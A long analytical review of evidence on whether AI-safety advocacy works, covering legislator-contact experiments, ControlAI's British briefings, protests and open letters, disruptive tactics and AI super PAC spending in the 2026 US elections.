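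None of these effects is distinguishable from zero. The failure in the Southern state is the most informative, because the advocate, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well, met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. A staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to a different group of legislators. Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer briefed them on, compared with 13.5% for the advocate and 16.3% with no briefing.

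Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information can persuade legislators, but that legislators are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist. Their figures support this only weakly, because the staffer happened to get more of the bills that were popular anyway. Correcting for that cuts the staffer's effect from about 10 points to 4.0, with a standard error of 3.1. An experiment the year before provides better support, as the same staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

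The tweet experiments are weaker evidence than their size suggests. In the first two, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but gave only some of them a one-page research report, so the comparison measures the effect of the report, not of being lobbied. Very few legislators in any group tweeted, and none did in the last experiment. The lobbying also came late, when the proposals were largely settled. Finally, the researchers had to exclude party leaders, who decide which bills get a vote, because the college's lobbyist refused to randomize contact with them.

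Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, found that lobbying strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda but did not win over members of the committees handling them. They used records of the positions that organisations took on each bill in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Lobbying predicted outcomes best when it was against a proposal. The study was not randomised, and lobbyists may pick bills that are already in trouble. Still, it makes sense that opposition would be the better predictor, because opponents of an AI bill need to stop it at only one step.

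*Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (Serlin and You, 2025) found that lobbying had only small effects on votes in Congress. It moved members slightly towards their districts' opinion, since groups mostly lobby members whose voters already lean their way. Members do not have to disclose who lobbied them, so Serlin and You inferred it from lobbyists' campaign donations. They also found that members who are lobbied more on an issue tend to be more effective legislators on it. That fits a theory in which lobbyists mainly help their allies with research and drafting, and seldom convert opponents.

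The effect of contacting legislators may also depend on who does it and where. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which a call from an interest group's employee did not influence state legislators, while there was some evidence that constituents' calls did. They also cite an experiment by Grose and colleagues in which lobbying a legislator's staff changed the legislator's public position only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner.

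### Who gets a meeting

A briefing can work only if someone in the office agrees to hear it. Kalla and Broockman, in *Evidence that Legislators Grant Special Access to Donors*, tested whether donors get meetings more easily. An environmental group whose members were all donors, mostly small ones, asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. The group called its members "active political donors" in a random third of the requests and "concerned constituents" in the rest. The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended in 13% of the offices told that the members were donors and 2% of the others. Including other senior staff, the figures were 19% and 5%.

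The percentages represent few meetings. The smaller group was a third of the 191 offices, or about 64, so its 13% is about eight meetings, compared with about three in the larger group. The gap is still too large to be explained by chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The experiment measured access but not votes, so we can't tell from it whether the donors gained anything from their meetings.

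Earlier experiments by Michelle Chin and colleagues had seemed more reassuring. Magee recounts that congressional staff filling in a mock diary gave priority to constituents and no significant advantage to political action committees, which collect and give campaign money. The findings are compatible because Chin compared constituents with outsiders, while everyone in the later experiment was a constituent. Staff may also behave better in a mock exercise than they do at work. A local volunteer for an AI safety group with little money will probably get a meeting with a junior aide more easily than with the member of Congress.

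### From state legislatures to Congress

The two constituent experiments found large effects in conditions that suited messages unusually well. Few voters had contacted the legislators, the parties had not taken firm positions (at least on bullying), and legislators had to choose a side in an upcoming vote. The lobbyists offered policy details from an interested party and asked for an optional gesture. The constituents' messages unsurprisingly worked better, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

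Congress is harder to influence. Dickens reports that a member received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and perhaps 3,000 now, although he could not find a primary source for the second figure. At 3,000 contacts a week, twenty-two calls would be less than 1% of the total. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised and polarised issues. AI was well publicised by late 2026, so the Michigan result is a poor guide to a vote on a major frontier AI bill. It may be a better guide for biosecurity measures that few voters have heard of, such as synthesis screening, which means checking synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them for signs of dangerous use.

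Some evidence suggests that messages can still matter in Congress. In one survey of congressional staff, staff in about 70% of offices said that fewer than 50 personalised messages could be enough to make an undecided member consider a request. In 1985, after the House had moved towards a weak bill on cleaning up hazardous waste, the Sierra Club mobilised members in more than 200 districts. Five months later the House passed a stronger bill by 391 votes to 33. No experiment has separated the effect of the club's pressure from that of other events in those months. If the pressure helped, it did so by changing the text of the bill, since the final vote was not close.

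### What a few extra votes are worth

If constituents call 20 undecided state legislators, and the calls raise each one's chance of supporting a bill by the 12 percentage points found in Michigan, the bill gains an expected 2.4 votes (20 × 0.12). Whether this changes the outcome depends on how many of the 20 votes the bill needs. The odds below assume that each legislator would otherwise have had a 50% chance of voting yes and that each decides independently.

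| Votes needed from the 20 | Chance of passing without calls | Chance of passing with calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 11 | 41% | 81% |
| 15 | 2% | 17% |
| 18 | 0.02% | 0.6% |

The calls nearly double the bill's chances of passing when it needs about half of the undecided legislators, but have almost no effect when it needs only a few or nearly all of them. Most votes are not that close. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws, and leaders tend to count votes beforehand and hold back a bill that might lose. Real legislators also follow their parties, so they would not decide independently. Calls help a campaign most when it can identify a close vote in advance, which is hard, or influence whether a vote happens at all.

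Dickens estimated how many messages it takes to change a legislative outcome and how much they cost. He took the effect per message from the two experiments, reduced it to be cautious, and multiplied it by the number of legislators and by the chance that a one-point shift changes a result, which he estimated from records of votes in Congress. His median estimate for the Michigan legislature is 17,000 messages, with a 90% range of 6,200 to 130,000. For Congress, he scaled this up by population and doubled it because Congress gets more messages per person, which gave 2.2 million (810,000 to 17 million). He valued the volunteers' time at the equivalent of about $26 a message, so the median cost is $440,000 in Michigan, $3.1 million in California and $58 million in Congress.

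Those ranges are wide, but they may not account for the model's problems. It assumes each message adds about the same amount, although the Michigan experiment found that 65 calls had no more effect than 22. Dividing 12 points by 22 calls gives 0.55 points a call, and dividing by 65 gives 0.18. If only the first few messages count, the next thousand would add almost nothing.

No experiment in Congress supports applying the Michigan result there. If each of the 535 members receives 3,000 contacts a week, Congress receives about 1.6 million a week, so 2.2 million messages equal about ten days of contacts. That is not an implausible number for changing a vote, but no evidence confirms it.

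The model's reliance on past votes is another weakness. Close votes in Congress are often close because the parties disagree, and that is when members are hardest to move. If the model applies an average effect to those votes, it will overstate the value of messages.

Most importantly, changing one vote does not by itself pass a law. Dickens says he would probably pay $58 million for a federal version of California's frontier AI law, but his model leaves out getting the bill scheduled, passing the other chamber and surviving a veto, which were the main obstacles for a federal AI bill in 2026. He describes his conclusions as weakly to moderately held, and they make a stronger case for writing to a state legislator than for a mass campaign aimed at Congress.

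### Form letters to Congress

AI safety groups have made it easy to write to Congress. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has a "take action" tool on its *Superintelligent AI* website that lets users send their representatives a ready-made letter or write their own. The campaign group PauseAI and the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have similar email builders. Dickens found that the letters from ControlAI and the book's website raised the general danger but did not mention a particular bill.

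That makes the letters less useful to an office, because staff can more easily log a request to support a numbered bill. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a suitable bill on 23 September 2026, which would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until federal rules exist. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

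According to lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about three-quarters of them American. In a British experiment, 3.4% of supporters wrote to their MP after an advocacy group emailed to ask them, compared with 0.1% of those not emailed. If 3.4% of the list's roughly 150,000 Americans each wrote to their House member and two senators, Congress would get roughly 15,300 letters, or 29 per member. That is more than the 22 calls that worked in Michigan, but only about 1% of a member's weekly contacts, and many would be form letters.

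Campaigners can get more people to act by changing how they ask. Magee describes an experiment in which 3.7% of a health group's members signed a pledge after a standard email, but 11% signed when the email quoted their own earlier words. Frightening people may backfire. In two experiments with a total of 101,451 people, warnings that climate change threatened their food or health made recipients more concerned but cut petition signatures by 15% and 13%. Warnings about human extinction may affect people differently, but a campaign that depends on them would do well to test them.

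The letters' effect on Congress is hard to see because the main frontier AI bills were still waiting for a vote. The only documented gains are in the UK, where ControlAI's subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails that won an estimated five to ten parliamentary supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The estimate comes from lgonza and a co-author, who disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that they let ControlAI comment on their draft.

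### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI got most of its British supporters by meeting them. In December 2024 it had no parliamentary contacts. About three staff wrote to politicians, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked each to sign a public statement. The statement described superintelligent AI as a danger to national and global security and called on the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful systems. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed. About 48% of those who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting, so one meeting was roughly as effective as 500 to 1,000 emails.

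The lawmakers who agreed to meet were probably more sympathetic than the rest, and the statement did not commit anyone to a particular law. ControlAI intended it as a first step, to raise awareness and build a coalition before making the case for a prohibition, according to its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The signatories may also want different things. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, says in Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI.

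The campaign produced parliamentary activity. The Lords held two debates, and in one a peer urged the government to prevent superintelligence from being built in Britain and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment could be the first law to define superintelligence.

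On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because the government controls most of the debating time.

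The campaign is further from a law than the number of signatures suggests. Of the 125 politicians who had signed by May, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About 46 were therefore MPs, or 7% of the Commons. Even a much larger number of MPs could not pass a bill unless the government gave it parliamentary time, so backbench support matters mainly if it persuades ministers.

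lgonza counted at least 530 documented AI-related meetings between British ministers and the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't prove that the companies got their way. ControlAI had also chosen to concentrate on backbenchers.

Ministers have left open the possibility of a narrower law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that they were exploring targeted action on national security risks. A month later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that they were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. The campaign and the summer's incidents with AI agents may both have contributed to their interest, but there is no control group to separate their effects.

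lgonza argues that ControlAI is among the fastest recruiters of politicians in recent British campaigning, given its small staff and unfamiliar subject. That seems fair as a judgement of recruitment. But the campaign in the comparison that most clearly won a law, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask on climate change, had far wider support. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion in favour. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and it became law in 2008.

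## What protests and open letters change

Protests and open letters make a demand public, whereas an email to a legislator reaches one office. A march could influence a government by showing that people care enough about an issue to give up a day for it, which a poll can't show. It also brings together strangers who may go on to organise, canvass and give money, and it may get the issue into the news. Some protests make it harder for a government to do nothing by disrupting a business or embarrassing an official. Signing an open letter takes almost no effort, so the letter's effect depends more on who signs it than on how many people do.

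It is hard to tell whether protests and open letters work, because people protest most when opinion is already moving their way. A law that follows a big march might have passed without it.

### Rain and the Tea Party

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009, the US tax filing deadline, the new conservative Tea Party movement held rallies in 542 counties, drawing 440,000 to 810,000 people in total. Rain kept many others at home. Among counties with the same usual chance of rain, which ones get wet on a given day is close to random, so the wet counties show roughly what would have happened in the dry ones if their rallies had been smaller.

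Rain cut protest attendance by about half, a drop equal to 0.082% of a county's population. It also cut the Republican vote in the House elections a year and a half later by 1.04% of the population. Dividing the second figure by the first gives between 12 and 13 Republican votes for each additional protester, with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 21.

The rallies seem to have worked mostly by recruiting people. Dry counties later had about 13% more local organisers and roughly twice the turnout at the next year's rallies. They also got more local news coverage in the week of the first rally, but mostly not afterwards. Legislators responded too. Members from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote than members from wet ones on a conservative group's scorecard of 24 House votes in 2010.

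The figure of 12 votes per protester is right only if rain affected the vote solely by reducing attendance at the rallies. But a wet rally is probably also shorter and gloomier, which would make each protester's effect look larger than it was. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* lists 194 possible violations of this kind of assumption in studies that use weather. It is hard to see how one wet day in April could change an election the next year except through the rallies, so the objection weakens the exact figure more than the general finding.

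A bigger worry is that the results could be due to chance. Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis using rain on 627 April days from earlier years, which could not have affected the rallies. Rain on 9% of those days appeared to have an effect at least as large on the Republican share of the vote. For all the outcomes taken together, the figure was only 3%. The rallies probably mattered, but the evidence for any single effect is weaker than it first appears.

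### Most protests have done less

The Tea Party may be an exception. In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons (2024) examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects such as guns, climate, immigration and race. They compared opinion before and after each wave began, and compared counties with more protests to those with fewer. The protests set off a lot of internet activity but had minimal effects on almost everything else. An earlier version, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024), found that online interest returned to normal within two weeks. Even the Women's March of January 2017, which more than four million people joined, had no consistent effect on attitudes.

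The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after George Floyd's death in 2020, which increased both support for the Democrats and legislative activity on race. Even there, the protests' effects are difficult to separate from those of the killing itself, which millions of people watched on video.

Both studies may be right. The Tea Party rallies launched a movement whose members then turned to fundraising and elections, and a study of opinion in the weeks after a protest could miss such slow growth. Researchers also like to study famous movements, so a collection of single cases will overstate what a typical protest achieves. In *Do Protests Work?*, Michael Dickens (2025) reviewed only the strongest studies and put the probability that protests work in certain contexts at 90%, but he was unsure how far the results generalise.

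### What politicians notice in a demonstration

Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested which features of a protest persuade politicians. They visited 269 Belgian politicians, including members of parliament, party leaders and ministers, and showed each of them two invented television reports about a march for fairer treatment of asylum seekers. The demand stayed the same, but the reports randomly varied whether 500 or more than 5,000 people came and whether the protesters agreed with each other, stayed peaceful and planned to return. The politicians then rated, from 0 to 10, how much the issue interested them, how far they agreed and how likely they were to act.

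The larger crowd and a united message each raised the ratings for agreement, interest and action by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Peaceful behaviour raised agreement by 0.4 points but had no clear effect on interest or action. Plans to return had no clear effect on any of the three ratings.

These effects were small compared with the effect of the politicians' existing beliefs. On the interest scale, the model predicted a score of 9.4 for the politician most favourable to asylum seekers and 3.0 for the least favourable. The estimates for agreement add up to a gain of about 1.1 points for a march that did everything right over one that did everything wrong. Wouters and Walgrave asked about intentions a minute after the report, so they didn't measure later action. Every politician saw a protest, so the experiment can't show whether a poor demonstration is better than none.

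Two other Belgian studies give similar results. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests* describes an experiment in which 1,003 local politicians responded best to peaceful protests. Large protests did more to influence party agendas. In *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart tracked 25 issues from 1993 to 2000 and found that demonstrations increased political attention to an issue, partly through the media, though attention is only the first step towards an enforced rule.

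### ACT UP and AIDS drugs

Activists founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, in New York in March 1987, when AIDS was almost always fatal. The group became known for disruptive protests. On 11 October 1988, more than 1,000 ACT UP activists surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, and police arrested about 175 of them.

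A committee of ACT UP members also taught itself how drug trials work and took written proposals to officials. Under one proposal, called parallel track, patients who could not join a trial would get the experimental drug while the trial continued. Anthony Fauci, who ran much of the federal research on AIDS, endorsed the idea in June 1989, and patients began receiving a new drug this way that autumn. In 1990 activists and people with AIDS won seats on the committees that planned federal trials.

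ACT UP's role in some of the other victories credited to it is less clear. The FDA published rules for faster approval ten days after the protest at its headquarters, but Vice President George Bush had asked for them in August, as part of a drive to reduce regulation. Federal spending on AIDS research nearly tripled between 1987 and 1990, but it had already roughly doubled the year before, under a budget that Congress passed before ACT UP existed. Parallel track is better evidence of the group's influence, because officials adopted a specific idea the activists worked out. By 1994, some former members were asking the FDA for larger trials, because faster access meant that patients were getting drugs without anyone knowing whether they worked.

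Unlike most campaigners for AI rules, the activists did not need a vote in Congress. The FDA and the research institutes already had the authority to change how they ran trials, so the campaign could skip several steps at which a bill can stall.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign had many more supporters and a simpler demand. It called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks on compliance. About a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, and nine of the ten states that held referendums that year backed a freeze. In May 1983 the House passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The Senate rejected a freeze that October, and new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe a few weeks later. Most voters agreed with the campaign, but few seem to have chosen a president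 on that basis. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it.

The campaign's later influence is disputed. Reagan adopted a more conciliatory tone in January 1984, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap a class of missiles that included the ones the movement had tried to keep out of Europe. Admirers of the campaign argue that it made arms control a political necessity. Others credit Gorbachev, Reagan's horror of nuclear war, or the pressure that the new missiles put on Moscow. The campaign may well have led Reagan to negotiate sooner, but it seems unlikely that it could have produced the treaty without a Soviet leader who wanted one.

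A pause on advanced AI resembles the freeze more than parallel track, because no single agency could grant it. Rival governments would have to agree to it and check on each other.

### Protests about AI

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to training the most powerful models, drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November 2026, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Two weeks later, hundreds joined a London march organised by Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, and Pull the Plug UK. The Tea Party rallies of 2009 averaged 815 people, but more than 500 of them took place on one day. AI protests are still small. *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt*, an article in the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung, is about why worry about AI gets so few people onto the streets.

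Alliances could bring in more people. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United as partners for a walkout on 20 October. But partners also bring their own causes. The London marchers wanted AI regulation and, for environmental reasons, an end to the expansion of data centres. In the Belgian experiment, a mixed message reduced a march's effect by about as much as a crowd ten times the size increased it.

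Opponents also dispute what the crowds represent. In a conservative blog post, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) dismissed September's protests as staged, including a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026). If legislators believe that, they will learn little about voters from the turnout.

There is no good evidence that a protest has changed a frontier developer's plans. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike to demand that Anthropic pause its work towards human-level AI until safety rules were in place, but Anthropic continued. The paper also covers some successes. In 2018, after employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew a military AI contract and published principles against designing AI for weapons, which it dropped in 2025. In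 Peculiar, Missouri, residents campaigned against a planned data centre, and in October 2024 the town's board changed its land-use rules, which effectively ended the project. These protesters had leverage that a stranger outside an AI company's office lacks, because Google needed its engineers and the board members needed residents' votes.

### Open letters on AI

Four open letters show how the requests have changed since 2023.

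| Letter | What it asked for | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Thousands, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | No pause, and Musk announced his own AI company that July |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | A US executive order, an international summit and the first government AI safety institute, all by November |
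| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support | More than 100,000 people, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | Bills for a ban in Congress and the British Parliament in September 2026 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI research | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist | Calls by world leaders at the UN in September to rein in the race |

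The last column shows what happened after the letters, which the letters may not have caused. The pause letter is the clearest failure, since nobody paused, even though about 60% of Americans supported a pause in a poll cited by *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* credits the letter with stimulating debate about regulation and safety audits. That is plausible, but GPT-4 came out the same month and would have started much of that debate anyway.

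There is a stronger case that the extinction statement influenced governments. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* was meant, by its own account, to make severe risks easier to talk about, and ministers could raise extinction more comfortably once the heads of the leading companies had done so. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit about a week after the statement appeared. However, he had met three of those company heads a week before the statement, so private conversations could explain his decision equally well. The gains were also fragile. In January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to share safety test results with the government.

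Some critics thought the early letters did harm. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that AI ethics researchers accused the signatories of focusing on distant projections and neglecting how people build and use AI today. One researcher, Joanna Bryson, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". Others pointed out that some of the most prominent signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. This is a fair complaint about executives, who gain a reputation for responsibility without giving anything up, but it doesn't apply to university researchers with no model to pause.

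*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) anticipated the complaint by pointing to the competitive pressure against slowing down alone. The employees' request is also more modest than a pause, and a government could begin on it without agreeing that a pause is necessary. When world leaders raised the issue at the UN, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, but said the situation required practical solutions.

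Letters may also help campaigners find allies. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, include a teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Two other endorsers, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, signed the much more specific letter to Senate leaders that September. The two might have worked together anyway, but a broad declaration is an easy way to find out who is willing. There have also been narrow letters, such as one by AI company leaders in 2026 on DNA screening.

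### Whether disruption backfires

Members of StopAI, a small American group, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested several of them. PauseAI keeps its protests within the law. Research on climate activism gives some idea of which approach is wiser.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which people learned about activists who blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. Participants became less supportive of the group, less willing to join the climate movement and less favourable to climate policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme actions caused larger drops. Nylund and colleagues, in work described in Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), also found that extreme tactics turned people against the activists, but found no evidence of damage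 to the wider cause. Their two studies had only 689 participants in total, including 178 Australian psychology students, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Gethin and Pons found that real American protests generally caused no political backlash unless they turned violent.

Defenders of disruptive protest reply that a radical group can make moderate ones look reasonable, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Waging Nonviolence (2022) traces the idea to Herbert Haines, who studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that moderate groups received more money as radical ones became more active. Public sympathy for civil rights was also growing, so the radicals may not have caused the increase in donations.

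For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain twice. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking roads, also became more supportive of the moderate Friends of the Earth. Awareness was not randomly assigned, so people who were already warming to environmental groups may simply have paid more attention to the news. The experiment on extreme tactics tested for the same effect, but it did not appear.

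ACT UP's experience shows that unpopular protests need not end negotiations. In December 1989 its members interrupted Mass at St Patrick's Cathedral in New York, and politicians and newspapers condemned them. Activists still got their seats on the trial committees the following year, because they had useful proposals and officials had reasons to listen whether or not they liked them.

In experiments by Simpson and colleagues (2022), radical tactics by one group increased support for a more moderate group, but radical demands did not. *Do Words Matter* (2026) cites these experiments as evidence for the radical flank effect. The distinction matters for AI because PauseAI and ControlAI use moderate tactics but make radical demands. Their supporters might hope that a proposed ban on superintelligence makes mandatory audits look mild, and for them the results are discouraging.

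## What election spending and ballot measures change

People march and sign letters to persuade politicians already in office, but groups with enough money can also try to decide who gets elected. In the United States they work mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including on advertisements for or against a candidate, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. AI companies, executives and investors spent more this way on the elections of 3 November 2026 than ever before.

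### How election money could change policy

The obvious way for election spending to change policy is to help candidates who support AI safety standards defeat those who oppose them, but this changes a legislature slowly. A group that replaced ten members of the US House in one election, an extraordinary result, would have changed about 2% of the chamber.

The same money can also deter politicians it isn't spent against. If a super PAC ends one politician's career over a bill, hundreds of others may decide that a similar bill isn't worth the risk. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, provided the model. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Fairshake built up a large reserve, punished candidates who wanted stricter rules and supported friendly ones in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake claimed the credit, according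 to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Even if the money hadn't decided the race, Brown's loss could deter other senators who believed that it might have.

A super PAC can also reward allies in districts that one party nearly always wins. The real contest there is the primary, in which the party's voters choose their candidate. A few hundred thousand dollars can make a primary candidate much better known, and the winner may hold the seat for decades. Members presumably remember who helped them, and the experiment with donors' meeting requests suggests they may be more willing to meet such a group's lobbyists.

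### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). Its leaders told Axios that they consider rapid AI development crucial to the race with China and to economic security (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

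Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Both networks have one arm that spends on Democrats and another on Republicans. An affiliated non-profit, Public First Action, said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, 2026, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had given $20 million of that, and it gave another $20 million in late July (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). By these figures, Anthropic had supplied a quarter of the money by the end of June and at most 40% after the second gift. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using its money on elections, but the gift can still help campaigns indirectly by paying for other work and freeing other donors' money for campaigning.

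Published totals for the 2026 elections range from $29 million to $250 million because they count different things:

- AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which Sataua cites.
- Pro-AI groups alone had spent just over $29 million directly on candidates by late October, according to Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*.
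- AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups by late September, as Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates. Groups can hold such donations back or spend them on things other than federal races.
- The $250 million includes crypto. White puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI and fits the tracker.

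Even the careful spending totals may be incomplete. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks' biggest contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District on 23 June. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. Leading the Future made him its main target and spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. These sums match the total of over $23 million that the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported for groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The news aggregator AInauten attributes $19.3 million to pro-Bores groups with Anthropic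 links, so the sum depends on which committees count as part of the network. Total outside spending passed $40 million, the most in any House primary that year.

Bores came second with 35% of the vote, behind Micah Lasher with 39.1%. Lasher, another assembly member and a former aide to the New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, had co-sponsored the same state AI law and also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had wanted Bores to lose, but Lasher did not share its views either. He agreed with much of what Public First stood for, though that group had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future on the losing side.

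Nobody knows how many votes, if any, Bores lost because of the attacks. Earle writes that Lasher benefited from them. WYSU found that the ads, mailers and texts seemed mainly to make Bores better known in a crowded field. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued before the vote that the crypto industry's approach does not work for AI. One plausible reason is that few voters have strong feelings about crypto, so they don't mind if the industry paid for attacks on its critics over other issues. Many voters already distrusted AI companies, and an attack from those companies could make a candidate more appealing. But Bores also had at least $15 million of friendly advertising, which would have raised his profile by itself.

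The primary mattered more as a warning to other politicians. Leading the Future reported $34 million in hand in late October, enough for about four more campaigns of that size, and any legislator who wrote an AI bill could fear being the target of one. Nathan Calvin of Encode says in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that the group entered the race as a frightening force, but that politicians didn't seem particularly afraid of it afterward. Encode campaigns for AI regulation, so Calvin has an interest in politicians believing this.

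Some politicians' behaviour supports him. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PAC money in his state senate campaign and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Members of Congress also proposed several strict AI bills that autumn, which would have been unlikely if the threat had terrified them. But successful deterrence is hard to detect, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write. A cautious politician could also notice that Bores lost even with $15 million of help, and few sponsors of an AI bill could count on that much.

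### What the money bought in November

AI groups spent cautiously in the general election. Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Crypto groups spent more in competitive races. On election night, White's tracker page, *Election results*, listed $112 million in general-election spending from both industries, including $92.4 million in competitive races. Most of that $92.4 million came from crypto groups, including most of the $64 million they spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

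Sledge's sources think the AI groups held back because they realised how unpopular the industry had become. They may be right. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But a group that mainly wants allies in Congress has good reason to prefer safe seats even if its industry is popular.

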